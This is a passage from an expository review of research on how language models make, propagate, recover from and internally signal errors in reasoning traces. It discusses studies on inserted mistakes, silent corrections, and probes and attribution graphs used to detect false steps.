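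The 42.9 per cent is probably an underestimate. When the small Llama model continued the pupils' traces that came with the original problems, it reached the recorded answer only 70.2 per cent of the time, so the model itself likely caused some of the failures. Other traces were plainly contrived. In one for the spoon problem, Claude correctly worked out that the package held 10 spoons, then subtracted 6 for no good reason and got 4.

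Ikram and colleagues discarded traces that failed either check and merged those with the same misconception, which left 3,453 traces for 1,848 questions. For 52.6 per cent of these questions, at least two different mistakes explained the same wrong answer. Since the pupils were simulated and a language model decided which mistakes were different, this figure does not measure how often real pupils or models make each mistake. But it does show that an analyst who finds one rule that fits a wrong answer should expect to find others.

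Capable models were poor at following a flawed trace. With no examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the pupil's wrong answer 21.6 per cent of the time and the correct answer 70.4 per cent of the time, despite instructions to preserve every mistake. It is therefore safer to calculate a rule's predictions with an ordinary program than to ask a language model to follow the rule. Ikram and colleagues cite MalruleLib, a collection of documented misconceptions written as such programs.

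### How repeatable are models' errors?

Few researchers have carried the test through to its last step with a language model, but several have measured whether errors repeat. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They usually collected at least 30 responses to each question and divided the error into two parts:

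error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average response is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its responses differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model gives the same wrong response every time.

The decomposition is easiest to follow on a single multiple-choice question with four options, where A is correct. The chosen option has a value of 1 and the others 0, and error is the squared distance from the right answer.

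| Responses over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A in 40%, and B, C and D in 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| All four equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Half the error of a model that guesses at random, as in the last row, still counts as bias, because its average response is far from A. Bias in this sense is therefore not the same as a systematic fault. Even when a model always answers B, the cause might be a wrong rule, a single wrong fact or a faulty answer key. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on probabilities rather than squared distance, and got similar results with both.

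The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models produced longer traces. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared responses to the same question. Responses with longer-than-usual reasoning were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate.

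Length itself may not cause the incoherence. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a trace becomes unusually long because the model is already having trouble with the problem. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

These results suggest that a second run is more likely to go differently when the trace is long and the question is hard. They are weaker evidence about individual steps, because Hägele and colleagues measured final outcomes. A model could apply the same wrong rule in every run and then slip in different ways, which would look like variance. It could also reach the same wrong answer by a different route each time.

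Averaging several responses reduces variance but not bias. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of responses averaged. Repeated sampling can therefore filter out slips and leave the consistent errors to study.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a filter of this kind on problems made from templates, in which only the details change. In one template, 86 per cent of a small Qwen mathematics model's failures occurred when the number of cups of water was 1. In another, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers conclude that failures are systematic, and these clearly aren't evenly scattered slips. But knowing that 2/7 causes trouble only helps predict which problems the model will get wrong, and Brown and VanLehn also required predicting the wrong answers themselves.

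### Errors that several models share

When different models make the same unusual mistake, chance is a poor explanation. In *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, Rathva (2026) gave 15 competition-level problems to three reasoning models and examined their 11 errors. In two of these, models independently reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. A majority vote among the models corrected none of the 11 errors.

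The sample is so small that the confidence interval for the share of shared errors runs from 2 to 52 per cent. Another eight errors occurred because the model ran out of space while following a sound approach, so they may contain no false step. Before classifying a failure as a slip or a fault, it helps to check that the model finished.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar pattern in everyday reasoning. Mistakes that seemed peculiar to one model recurred in others, often on the same item. When people answered the same questions twice, their accuracy on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.60, so inattention could not explain all the human errors either.

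Shared errors may come from shared training data, a question that is easy to misread in a particular way, or a wrong answer key, which would make several correct models look wrong together. Comparing categories across groups gives even weaker evidence. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that language models' errors fall into categories in roughly human proportions. But two groups could have the same proportion of calculation errors even if one follows a wrong rule and the other makes slips.

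### When one slip leads to another

The calculation with ten problems assumed that errors are independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this on a task that involves almost no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −7, naming "apple" and then "chair" takes the total from 0 to 12 to 5.

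If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to about 693 steps.

Most models in the first experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Its accuracy on individual turns was falling. Sinha and colleagues judged each update against the model's own previous total, so they did not count an earlier mistake again when it carried forward.

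These errors look like slips, because the models had the plan and the numbers and could perform a single step. They could also come from a systematic fault that appears only later, such as trouble handling the larger totals that build up over many turns. The next experiment makes that explanation less likely for large models.

Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect after an error-free history, so the length of the conversation and the size of the totals can't have reduced their accuracy much. Their accuracy fell as the proportion of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to follow earlier mistakes with more mistakes.

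Errors are easy to misclassify from a single trace. Five arithmetic mistakes in a row look like a systematic fault, but they may be one slip followed by others that it made more likely. The model might do the same sums correctly in a fresh conversation, so each prediction should be tested in a new one.

Qwen3 models that wrote a trace before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may explain this, or it may be because the set-up removed their earlier traces and they worked out each turn from scratch. Models without traces also did better when the researchers removed their history. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a mistake early in a long trace makes later mistakes in the same trace more likely.

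*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that on most of its tasks, models were less likely to get an item right when they had got more of the earlier items wrong. This held for reasoning models too. But the models made these mistakes naturally, and a hard problem will produce more errors both early and late even if the early ones don't influence the later ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change an early step and leave the problem as it is.

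## Do later steps follow from the first error?

After its first error, a model can use the wrong value in later steps, correct it openly, or reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Which of these happens is evidence of how much the model relies on the text it has written.

### Errors on a computation graph

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) classifies these outcomes with a computation graph. Each node holds a value, and arrows lead to it from the values used to compute it. The graph for (2 + 3) × 4 has five nodes: the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the sum 5, and the product 20. Arrows lead from 2 and 3 to 5, and from 5 and 4 to 20.

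The researchers build a second graph from the model's trace and compare it with the correct one. For each node, they check whether the value is right and whether it follows from the calculation the model wrote for that node.

| What the model writes | Is the value right? | Does the calculation hold? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | Yes | Yes | Fully correct |
| 2 + 3 = 6 | No | No | Local error |
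| 6 × 4 = 24, after 2 + 3 = 6 | No | Yes | Propagated error |
| 6 × 4 = 20, after 2 + 3 = 6 | Yes | No | Restoration error |

A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, while a propagated error is a correct calculation from at least one wrong input. A restoration error has the right value even though the calculation does not produce it. The first false step is 2 + 3 = 6 in all three faulty cases, so t_err alone does not distinguish them.

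The definitions do not cover every step. If the model writes 6 × 4 = 25, the input, the calculation and the value are all wrong, and none of the types fits. If it writes 6 × 4 = 20 and then 20 + 1 = 21, the last step has correct inputs and a correct result, but it does not count as fully correct because that label requires every earlier node to be correct, and the 6 is wrong.

### What the models of 2023 did

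Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 with worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 after training it on scratchpads. The tasks were long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing two adjacent ones. These results are now dated. Without examples, GPT-4 got only 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

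Nearly all the nodes close to the inputs were fully correct, but the share of correct nodes fell sharply towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagated errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models could perform single steps but failed to plan and combine them. The counts give only weak support for that conclusion, because one local error can produce many propagated ones. If a model makes a mistake at step 3 of a 12-step chain and performs every other step correctly, the trace has one local error and nine propagated errors.

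Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the number-choosing task. In multiplication, 82.3 per cent of the correct answers to 4-digit by 2-digit problems, a size not included in training, had at least one error in the graph. Dziri and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized answers, since multiplications probably appear in pretraining data with their answers more often than with the intermediate steps.

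The 82.3 per cent figure may rest on few traces, because it is a share of correct answers only and the trained models did very badly on problem sizes outside their training. The researchers also treated any node missing from the correct graph as wrong, which could mark valid reasoning as wrong if it took an unexpected form.

Models rarely reached the right answer after an error in the chain on a task where memorized answers could not help. In *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2023) gave small T5 models randomly generated equations, such as A = 1 and B = 2 + A, and asked for the value of one variable. On problems that needed 12 equations, models trained to write the shortest solution got the whole chain right 76.7 per cent of the time and the answer right 77.7 per cent of the time, so very few correct answers can have come with a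 faulty chain.

Aoki and colleagues also read all 32 wrong answers from one run and found that 53 per cent came from copying errors. In their example, the model copies B = 2 + A as B = 6 + A, then correctly substitutes A = 1 and gets 7. The comparison with multiplication is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it is consistent with the suspicion that memorized answers can hide a faulty trace.

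### How recovery changes the arithmetic

Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that long chains are likely to fail. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong when its input is right, and c the greatest chance that it comes out right when its input is wrong. If s_n is the chance of having the right value after n steps, then

s_n ≤ (1 − ε)s_{n−1} + c(1 − s_{n−1}).

The first term covers chains that were right and stay right, and the second covers chains that recover. As n grows, the upper bound on s_n approaches c/(c + ε).

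With a 1 per cent error rate per step and no recovery, the chance of being right after 100 steps is about 37 per cent. If 1 per cent of wrong values recover at each step, the chance of being right approaches 50 per cent in the long run, and if 9 per cent recover, it approaches 90 per cent. Dziri and colleagues assumed that the recovery rate was tiny because they treated recovery as a lucky coincidence. A model that can find and repair its mistakes may have a much higher recovery rate, so we can conclude little about such a model from their argument until someone measures how often it recovers.

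These traces were unedited, so Dziri and colleagues acknowledge they could establish only a correlation between a step and the text before it. A more direct test is to put a wrong value into a trace and see what the model writes next.

### Inserting a mistake and continuing the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of a trace the original model had written so that it contained a mistake. They then deleted everything after that sentence, let the original model continue, and checked whether its final answer changed.

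One question stated that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two and got 7.2 per cent, which was one of the choices. After the researchers changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent. This was not a choice, so it picked 4.67 per cent.

The example also shows a weakness in the test. The choice closest to 6 per cent was 7.2, the original answer. If the model had picked it, the test would have recorded no change, even though the error had carried through the whole calculation.

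Lanham and colleagues summarized the effect of a mistake on a scale from 0 (the answer never changed) to 1 (it always changed). The table gives results for five of the eight sets.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Effect of an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.23 |
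| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.07 |

The model depended most on its trace in algebra, where the trace also improved accuracy most, and hardly at all on easy science questions. On LogiQA, the model often changed its answer when the trace contained mistakes, which shows that it was following the trace, even though the trace barely improved its accuracy.

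Some of the changed answers may be due to chance, because a model that regenerates the rest of a trace on a hard question can reach a different answer even without an inserted mistake. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by cutting the trace short and asking for an answer immediately. The eight sets of questions ranked in almost the same order on both tests. They also found that, on most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces.

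### Where the mistake is and whether the model mentions it

A changed answer shows that the mistake had an effect, but an unchanged answer can arise in several ways. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguished two of them by reading what the model wrote after an inserted error. They call a recovery "faithful" if the model points out the mistake and corrects it, and "unfaithful" if it reaches the right answer without mentioning that anything was wrong. Both labels depend only on the text.

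One study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on arithmetic word problems. For each model and each of four datasets, the researchers took 300 traces with correct answers and sound reasoning, changed a number in each, and let the model continue from there. They checked by hand that using the wrong number would lead to a wrong answer.

One experiment, with GPT-4 only, varied where the error was. The three kinds of error can be illustrated with (2 + 3) × 4:

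- in a copying error, the trace correctly reads 2 + 3 = 5 but then continues with 6 × 4;
- in a calculation error, the trace reads 2 + 3 = 6 and stops there;
- in a propagated calculation error, the trace reads 2 + 3 = 6 and repeats the 6 in the next step.

GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors and least often from propagated calculation errors. This is consistent with GPT-4 checking numbers against the surrounding text, because the correct number is still in the text after a copying error, while a propagated error repeats the wrong number and makes it seem better supported. Acknowledged recoveries followed the same order, but the position of the error had a smaller effect on unacknowledged recoveries.

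The researchers also varied the size of the error by adding either 1 or 101 to the correct number. All three models recovered more often from the larger error. With GPT-4, acknowledged recoveries became more common and silent ones less common. With Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, most of the increase was in silent recoveries.

Scattering ten wrong characters through the earlier text also made all three models recover more often from the wrong number, perhaps because it made the whole trace look unreliable. Telling the models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes" increased acknowledged recoveries in every model and generally reduced silent ones.

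Yee and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce acknowledged and silent recoveries. A single mechanism could also explain GPT-4's results. If the model has one way of detecting errors and mentions only the obvious ones, larger errors would turn silent recoveries into acknowledged ones. This does not explain the results for Claude 3 Opus, where larger errors made acknowledged recoveries slightly rarer and silent ones much more common.

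Inserted errors may also be unusually easy to recover from. The model had already solved each problem correctly, so it could produce the right number. When a model makes its own mistake, whatever caused the mistake may still affect the next step.

### What happens to errors in long traces

Models trained to write long traces often make several attempts and check their own work, so the final answer may not depend on an earlier error. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) maps these dependencies in 1,260 traces from five models, three of them trained for long reasoning. The questions came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debating topics.

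They divide each trace into sentences or clauses and give each piece one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning, assumption, reflection or conclusion. They then draw arrows from earlier pieces to later ones, using 14 kinds of arrow, including one for a piece that follows from another, one for a plan to verify something, and one for a piece that contradicts or corrects an earlier one. A sentence that concludes that x is 17 and then proposes to double-check becomes two pieces, because its halves need different labels.

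With the arrows in place, Lee and colleagues could follow each wrong step towards the final answer. In the three reasoning models, the wrong steps divided as follows:

| What became of the wrong step | Share of wrong steps |
|---|---|
| It did not connect to the final answer | 79.6% |
| It connected to a correct final answer | 6.0% |
| It connected to a wrong final answer | 14.4% |

Many of the unconnected errors were in attempts that the model abandoned. The first false step in a long trace may therefore be unrelated to a wrong final answer. But these percentages cover all wrong steps, and the pattern may be different for first errors. A single long detour can also add dozens of unconnected errors to the count.

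If a model tries a wrong approach, drops it and solves the problem another way, the trace may accurately record what it did. Such abandoned attempts therefore do not support Lee and colleagues' view that the weak link between errors and answers is a sign of unfaithfulness. The 6.0 per cent are more puzzling, because there the written argument relies on a wrong step and still reaches the right answer.

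Some false steps are also deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes something false to derive an impossible result, and the steps in between should follow from that assumption. Lee and colleagues found 161 cases of this kind, and 2,514 in which the model tried one possibility after another. A checker that tests only whether each statement is true would mark sound reasoning of this kind as a series of errors.

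### Repairs along the way

Lee and colleagues found that models checked recent steps about 19 times per trace, compared with 6 times for finished answers. In one chemistry trace, the model gave the weight of a group of atoms as 31, wrote "Wait", and recalculated it as 45.

When a model explicitly corrected a step, 64 per cent of the original steps were right, compared with 84 per cent of the replacements. Of the replacements, 20 per cent contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5 per cent of the original steps. These corrections suggest that c, the chance of recovering from a wrong value, is well above zero in such models, and the argument about long chains would need to account for this.

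However, the first pair of figures is odd. If 64 per cent of the originals and 84 per cent of their replacements were right, both were right in at least 48 per cent of pairs, even though one is supposed to contradict or correct the other. The model may have replaced sound steps with better ones, or some labels may be wrong.

Gemini models made nearly all the labels, dividing the traces, drawing the arrows and judging whether each step was correct. On traces that people had also labelled, the models scored 0.865 out of 1 for the type of piece but only 0.646 for the arrows. When the researchers corrected 30 automatic annotations by hand, the score for arrows was 0.869. That score is probably higher because the researchers started from the model's own labels.

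Missing arrows can greatly affect the 79.6 per cent figure, because one gap can disconnect an error from the answer. If the labeller finds nine out of ten real arrows, it would find every arrow in a five-arrow route only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Invented arrows would have the opposite effect, so the figure could be too high or too low. The arrows also describe how a reader would connect the text, and they matched poorly with dependencies that the researchers measured inside one model.

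### An unsuccessful search for silent corrections

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for restoration errors in natural traces and reported a negative result. They gave thousands of questions from three collections of school and university mathematics and physics to five models, none of which was trained to write long traces. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search the correct solutions for mistakes that the solving model had corrected without saying so.

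It flagged between 0.00 and 2.14 per cent of correct solutions, depending on the model and the dataset. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the rate was no higher than 0.12 per cent for any model. Arcuschin and colleagues found no evidence of restoration errors except where the models had probably seen the questions in training.

The paper's evidence for memorization is weak. It shows that Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recall parts of old Putnam problems, but this test used neither those models nor those problems. At least one flagged solution can be explained without memorization. In that problem, Bernadette has a 16-minute drive to a film premiere and wants to arrive 5 minutes before Wayne, whose drive takes 4 minutes. The model first wrote that she must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives. In the next step it added 16 and 5 to get 21 minutes, then subtracted Wayne's 4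 to get the correct answer, which is that she must leave 17 minutes before he leaves.

Arcuschin and colleagues count this as a restoration error because the model replaced the 9 without comment. But the 21 is fully correct on Dziri and colleagues' graph, because it comes from the correct values 16 and 5. Lee and colleagues would presumably call the 9 an error that does not connect to the answer. The three studies therefore count different things, and they also divide by different totals.

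| Study | What it counts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziri and colleagues | Correct answers with any error in the graph | Correct answers to 4-digit by 2-digit multiplications | 82.3% |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Correct solutions with a silent correction, leaving out errors in unused steps | Correct solutions | 0.00–2.14% |
| Lee and colleagues | Wrong steps connected to a correct answer | Wrong steps in long traces | 6.0% |

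The rates are shares of different totals, which alone could account for much of the gap. Suppose a model makes an error in 1 per cent of the solutions that reach the correct answer, and silently corrects every one. Arcuschin and colleagues would report 1 per cent, but the share of errors corrected would be 100 per cent. Their questions were also easier for the models than multiplications outside the training range, so there were probably fewer errors to correct.

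The labels in this search aren't reliable enough to support a precise rate either. In one flagged solution, about a dragon that breathes fire for 1,000 feet, the supposed error was a remark that no later step used, and the researchers' own rule excludes such remarks. In another, the model got a negative price for a banana, stated that the problem must contain a mistake and continued with the positive value, so the correction wasn't silent. The search suggests that silent corrections are rare in correct solutions to ordinary problems, but it doesn't contradict the finding that models can make them.

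### When an inherited error counts as wrong

Labeling every step also requires a rule for steps whose only flaw is that they build on an earlier mistake. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a rule for 3,872 traces in which models answer questions about sound recordings.

Suppose step 1 of a trace wrongly reports a dog's bark. Step 2 counts as correct if it only repeats or organizes what the model has so far, but as wrong if it uses the bark to rule out an answer. In that case, it gets the same error type as the original mistake, a claim about a sound that isn't there, rather than faulty reasoning. A step that retracts the claim about the bark counts as correct.

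Claims about whether a sound is present make up 32 per cent of the wrong steps, and reasoning errors make up less than 9 per cent. These are not shares of originating errors, because the rule also counts later steps that rely on an earlier error. If a model reports a bark that isn't in the audio and relies on it in three later steps, all four steps count as errors about whether a sound is present.

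The instructions for the models that made the first labels go further, telling them to count a false claim as an error only if it appears in the final answer or if a later step towards that answer relies on it. Under this rule, most of the 79.6 per cent of errors that Lee and colleagues found unconnected would count as correct steps. The first-error label could also move. If nothing relies on a false remark in step 2, for example, the label would go to the next false step that meets the rule.

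Zhao and colleagues' rule is sensible for finding errors that affect an answer, but annotators must judge both whether a claim is false and whether later steps use it. Yeadon and colleagues tried to avoid the second judgement by marking abandoned errors too.

### Measuring how far an error can grow

An alternative to labelling steps is to calculate how sensitive later steps are to earlier ones. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) represents each step as a list of numbers. A matrix J_i^(t) describes how the output at a later step t responds to a small change at an earlier step i. Its norm, ‖J_i^(t)‖, is the largest factor by which it can magnify such a change.

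An error can reach step t directly or through the steps in between, so the total amplification adds up all the routes:

ρ_i^(t) = ‖J_i^(t)‖ + Σ ‖J_k^(t)‖ ρ_i^(k),

where the sum runs over the steps k between i and t. For each norm, the researchers take the largest value over all inputs. They prove that the gap between the model's loss when it continues from its own steps and its loss when it continues from correct steps cannot exceed a limit that depends on these amplification factors.

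The effect of an error on a later step depends on the number of routes between them as well as the size of each direct effect. Suppose every norm is 0.5, so that each direct effect halves the error. If each step depends only on the one before, an error shrinks to about 0.06 of its size after four steps. But if each step depends on all the earlier ones, the sum over all routes is about 1.69 after four steps, so the error may grow.

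Li and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models to carry out graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths, and compared the limit with the measured gap over one to six steps. Both rose steeply with the number of steps, but the limit was about 8 times the measured gap for Qwen-1.5B and between 100,000 and a million times the gap for Llama-1B and Gemma-2B. The measure may help compare versions of one model, but it cannot predict how much a particular mistake will affect later steps.

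They also developed a training method that makes later steps less sensitive. The method reduced the measured amplification by a factor of 3 to 8 and raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 per cent over other methods across seven tasks, and by 8.2 per cent on longer inputs.

The calculation works best for small changes, and writing 6 instead of 5 may not be a small change to a network. Low amplification is good for accuracy, but Li and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that corrects errors from one that ignores its earlier steps. A model that ignored them completely would have no amplification, because no mistake in the trace could affect it.

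### What a silent recovery shows

If a model writes 2 + 3 = 6 and then 6 × 4 = 20, the written 6 cannot be the only source of the 20. The model may have recalled the answer from training, in which case the written calculation may have had no part in it. It may also have recomputed the answer from the question, since the 2, 3 and 4 are still in the input to every forward pass. Or the network may have had the correct sum internally and written the wrong digit because the sampler picked an unlikely token.

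In the last two cases, the model may well have added and then multiplied, as the trace suggests, and only the written 6 is misleading. The silent recovery therefore does not prove that the whole trace was unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

Researchers could test for recomputation by removing every mention of the 2 and the 3 from the model's context before it continues. If it writes 20 when those numbers are present and 24 when they are missing, it was using them to recompute the value. GPT-4's higher recovery rate after copying errors suggests that having the correct value in context helps it recover.

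Recomputation should also become harder as problems get longer. A model can probably work out (2 + 3) × 4 in one forward pass, so a wrong intermediate value would have little effect on its final answer. To recover when there are too many earlier steps to redo in one pass, the model would need to recall the answer, find the correct value elsewhere in the text, or write out the steps again.

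## Does a false step mark a failed computation inside the model?

A silent recovery doesn't show whether a wrong number in the trace reflects a wrong number inside the network. Researchers have investigated this by comparing written errors with the network's activations, the values it computes while producing each token.

Suppose a model writes 327 + 471 = 698, where the correct sum is 798. Its activations just before the 6 might predict the error. Its activations after the 6 might encode the error, differing from those after a correct digit. Or some of its activations might cause the error, so that changing them makes the model write 7. None of these findings implies the others. Activations can predict an error just because the sum is hard, and they can encode one afterward because the wrong digit is now part of the input.

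### Mapping the computation behind a step

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) looks for signs of failure in a map of how the network produced a step. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta, in four stages.

1. They replace a part of each layer, called the MLP, with a transcoder. An MLP transforms the information at one token, but its individual activations rarely have a clear meaning. A transcoder is a separately trained network that approximates the same transformation with 131,072 features, of which only 128 can be active at once. People can match some of these features to something recognizable, such as multiplication.
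2. They build an attribution graph for the step. A program starts from the tokens the model is most likely to write next and works backwards to the features and input tokens that contributed most to them. Each arrow in the graph has a weight for the strength of the influence.
3. They keep the parts of the graph that account for about 80 per cent of the influence and describe it with a list of numbers. These include how many features are active, how strongly and in which layers, how densely the arrows connect them, and how certain the model is of the next token.
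4. They train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The classifier does not use the meaning of any feature. The graphs also describe a substitute for the original network, in which transcoders approximate the MLPs they replace. Inaccuracies in that approximation could create a pattern or hide one.

The model evaluated logical expressions made of "True" and "False" and arithmetic expressions with up to ten operators, and it solved GSM8K problems. For the expressions, the researchers kept a step only if a program and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave it the same label. The program had the original model write out the simplified expression after each step, then checked whether its value was still correct. For GSM8K, only the larger model labeled the steps.

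Four of the researchers checked about 700 steps from the logic and arithmetic tasks. Their labels matched the larger model's on 84.1 per cent of steps, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier error, so Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first false step in each trace.

### How well the graphs identify false steps

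The main measure is AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen false step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are false | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC of the best other method | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| AUROC of CRV | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
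| Correct steps that CRV flags when it catches 95% of false ones | 79.17% | 37.09% | 79.61% |

AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, so CRV can score 92.47 and still be wrong about most of the steps it flags. If 120 of 10,000 arithmetic steps were false, catching 114 of them would mean also flagging about 3,660 correct steps, and only 3 per cent of the flags would be right. On GSM8K, about 8 per cent would be right, hardly better than the 6.6 per cent from flagging steps at random. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

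The other methods may also have been weak baselines. They included simple probes on the model's activations, which scored about 54 on arithmetic. On GSM8K, these probes did best on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, so they had found almost nothing about the computation. None of the baselines used only a step's length or position, although both might affect the size of the graph.

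The structure of the graph mattered least, although Zhao and colleagues call the patterns they found "structural fingerprints" of error. When they removed the numbers that describe how the graph is connected, the arithmetic score fell only to 90.89. Removing the numbers that describe the features' activity and influence lowered it to 88.31.

The patterns also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below a method that needs no training, and one trained on logic scored 44.37, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 70.62. Zhao and colleagues infer that errors in different tasks come from different computations. Each classifier may also have partly learned which kinds of step the model tends to get wrong in the task it was trained on. Either way, the experiments did not reveal a general internal sign of a failed computation.

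### Graphs from before and after the step

CRV normally builds its graph at the last token of a step. By then, the false statement is part of the input, so the graph may show how the network processes the statement rather than how it generated it.

Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had started writing the step being classified. The arithmetic score was 85.95 before the step and 92.47 after it. On GSM8K the scores were almost the same, at 70.32 before and 70.17 after.

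Much of the signal is therefore predictive. It could come from a computation that is already going wrong, or from a problem that is hard for the model. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the signal, at least for the usual graphs, because CRV still outperformed other methods on arithmetic problems with the same number of operators.

The extra 6.5 points on arithmetic could come from how the model computes the step or from how it processes the result once it is written. Researchers could separate the two by inserting a false step that the model did not produce. If the graph looked the same as it does after the model's own errors, CRV would be detecting false text rather than failed computation.

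### Switching off a feature

To show that activations cause an error, researchers have to change them. Zhao and colleagues did this for two expressions.

One problem was (7*((5+9)+7)), which equals 147. The model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and added 7 to get 105. The arithmetic in the second step is right, but the step is false for this problem because the model should have added 7 to 14 first. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained a highly active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to that point and held the feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147.

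The model chose another operation when the feature was switched off, so the feature contributed to the wrong step. But a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next token, so it may only have passed on an error from earlier layers. The expression also had just two operations left, so anything that made multiplication less likely would have made the correct operation more likely. A stronger test would use many cases where the model multiplies too early, and would also switch off the feature in cases where multiplication is the correct next step.

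In the other expression, (-(5+(4*9))), the model reached 41, then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got the correct answer, −41.

Two repairs are too few to show how often CRV's flags lead to a cause, and they do not show whether an error is a slip or a systematic fault. If the fault is systematic, the multiplication feature should also activate too early in new expressions of the same form, and the wrong answers should be the ones that multiplying too early would produce.

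### Errors that are predictable at the equals sign

Simple probes give clearer evidence when applied to a single operation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and read its activations at the equals sign, before it had written any of the result.

One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. In the later layers, both were right more than 90 per cent of the time, although half of the model's answers in the data were wrong. If the model is about to answer 698 to 327 + 471, the probes should give 6 and 7, and their disagreement signals an error. Error detectors built on this idea were also more than 90 per cent accurate.

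Sun and colleagues conclude that the later activations hold partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the network does not fully use when it writes its answer. The probe for the correct digit could instead have been doing the addition itself, since the activations also contain the two numbers to be added. In that case, it should have succeeded at layer 5, from which probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. However, the correct first digit of the sum was readable only much later.

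They then tested the detectors on word problems that need only addition, using 685 steps that the model wrote as equations. The detectors were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and those trained on isolated sums reached about 85 per cent without further training. CRV's classifier transferred much less well from arithmetic to GSM8K, probably because the GSM8K errors included misread problems as well as wrong calculations.

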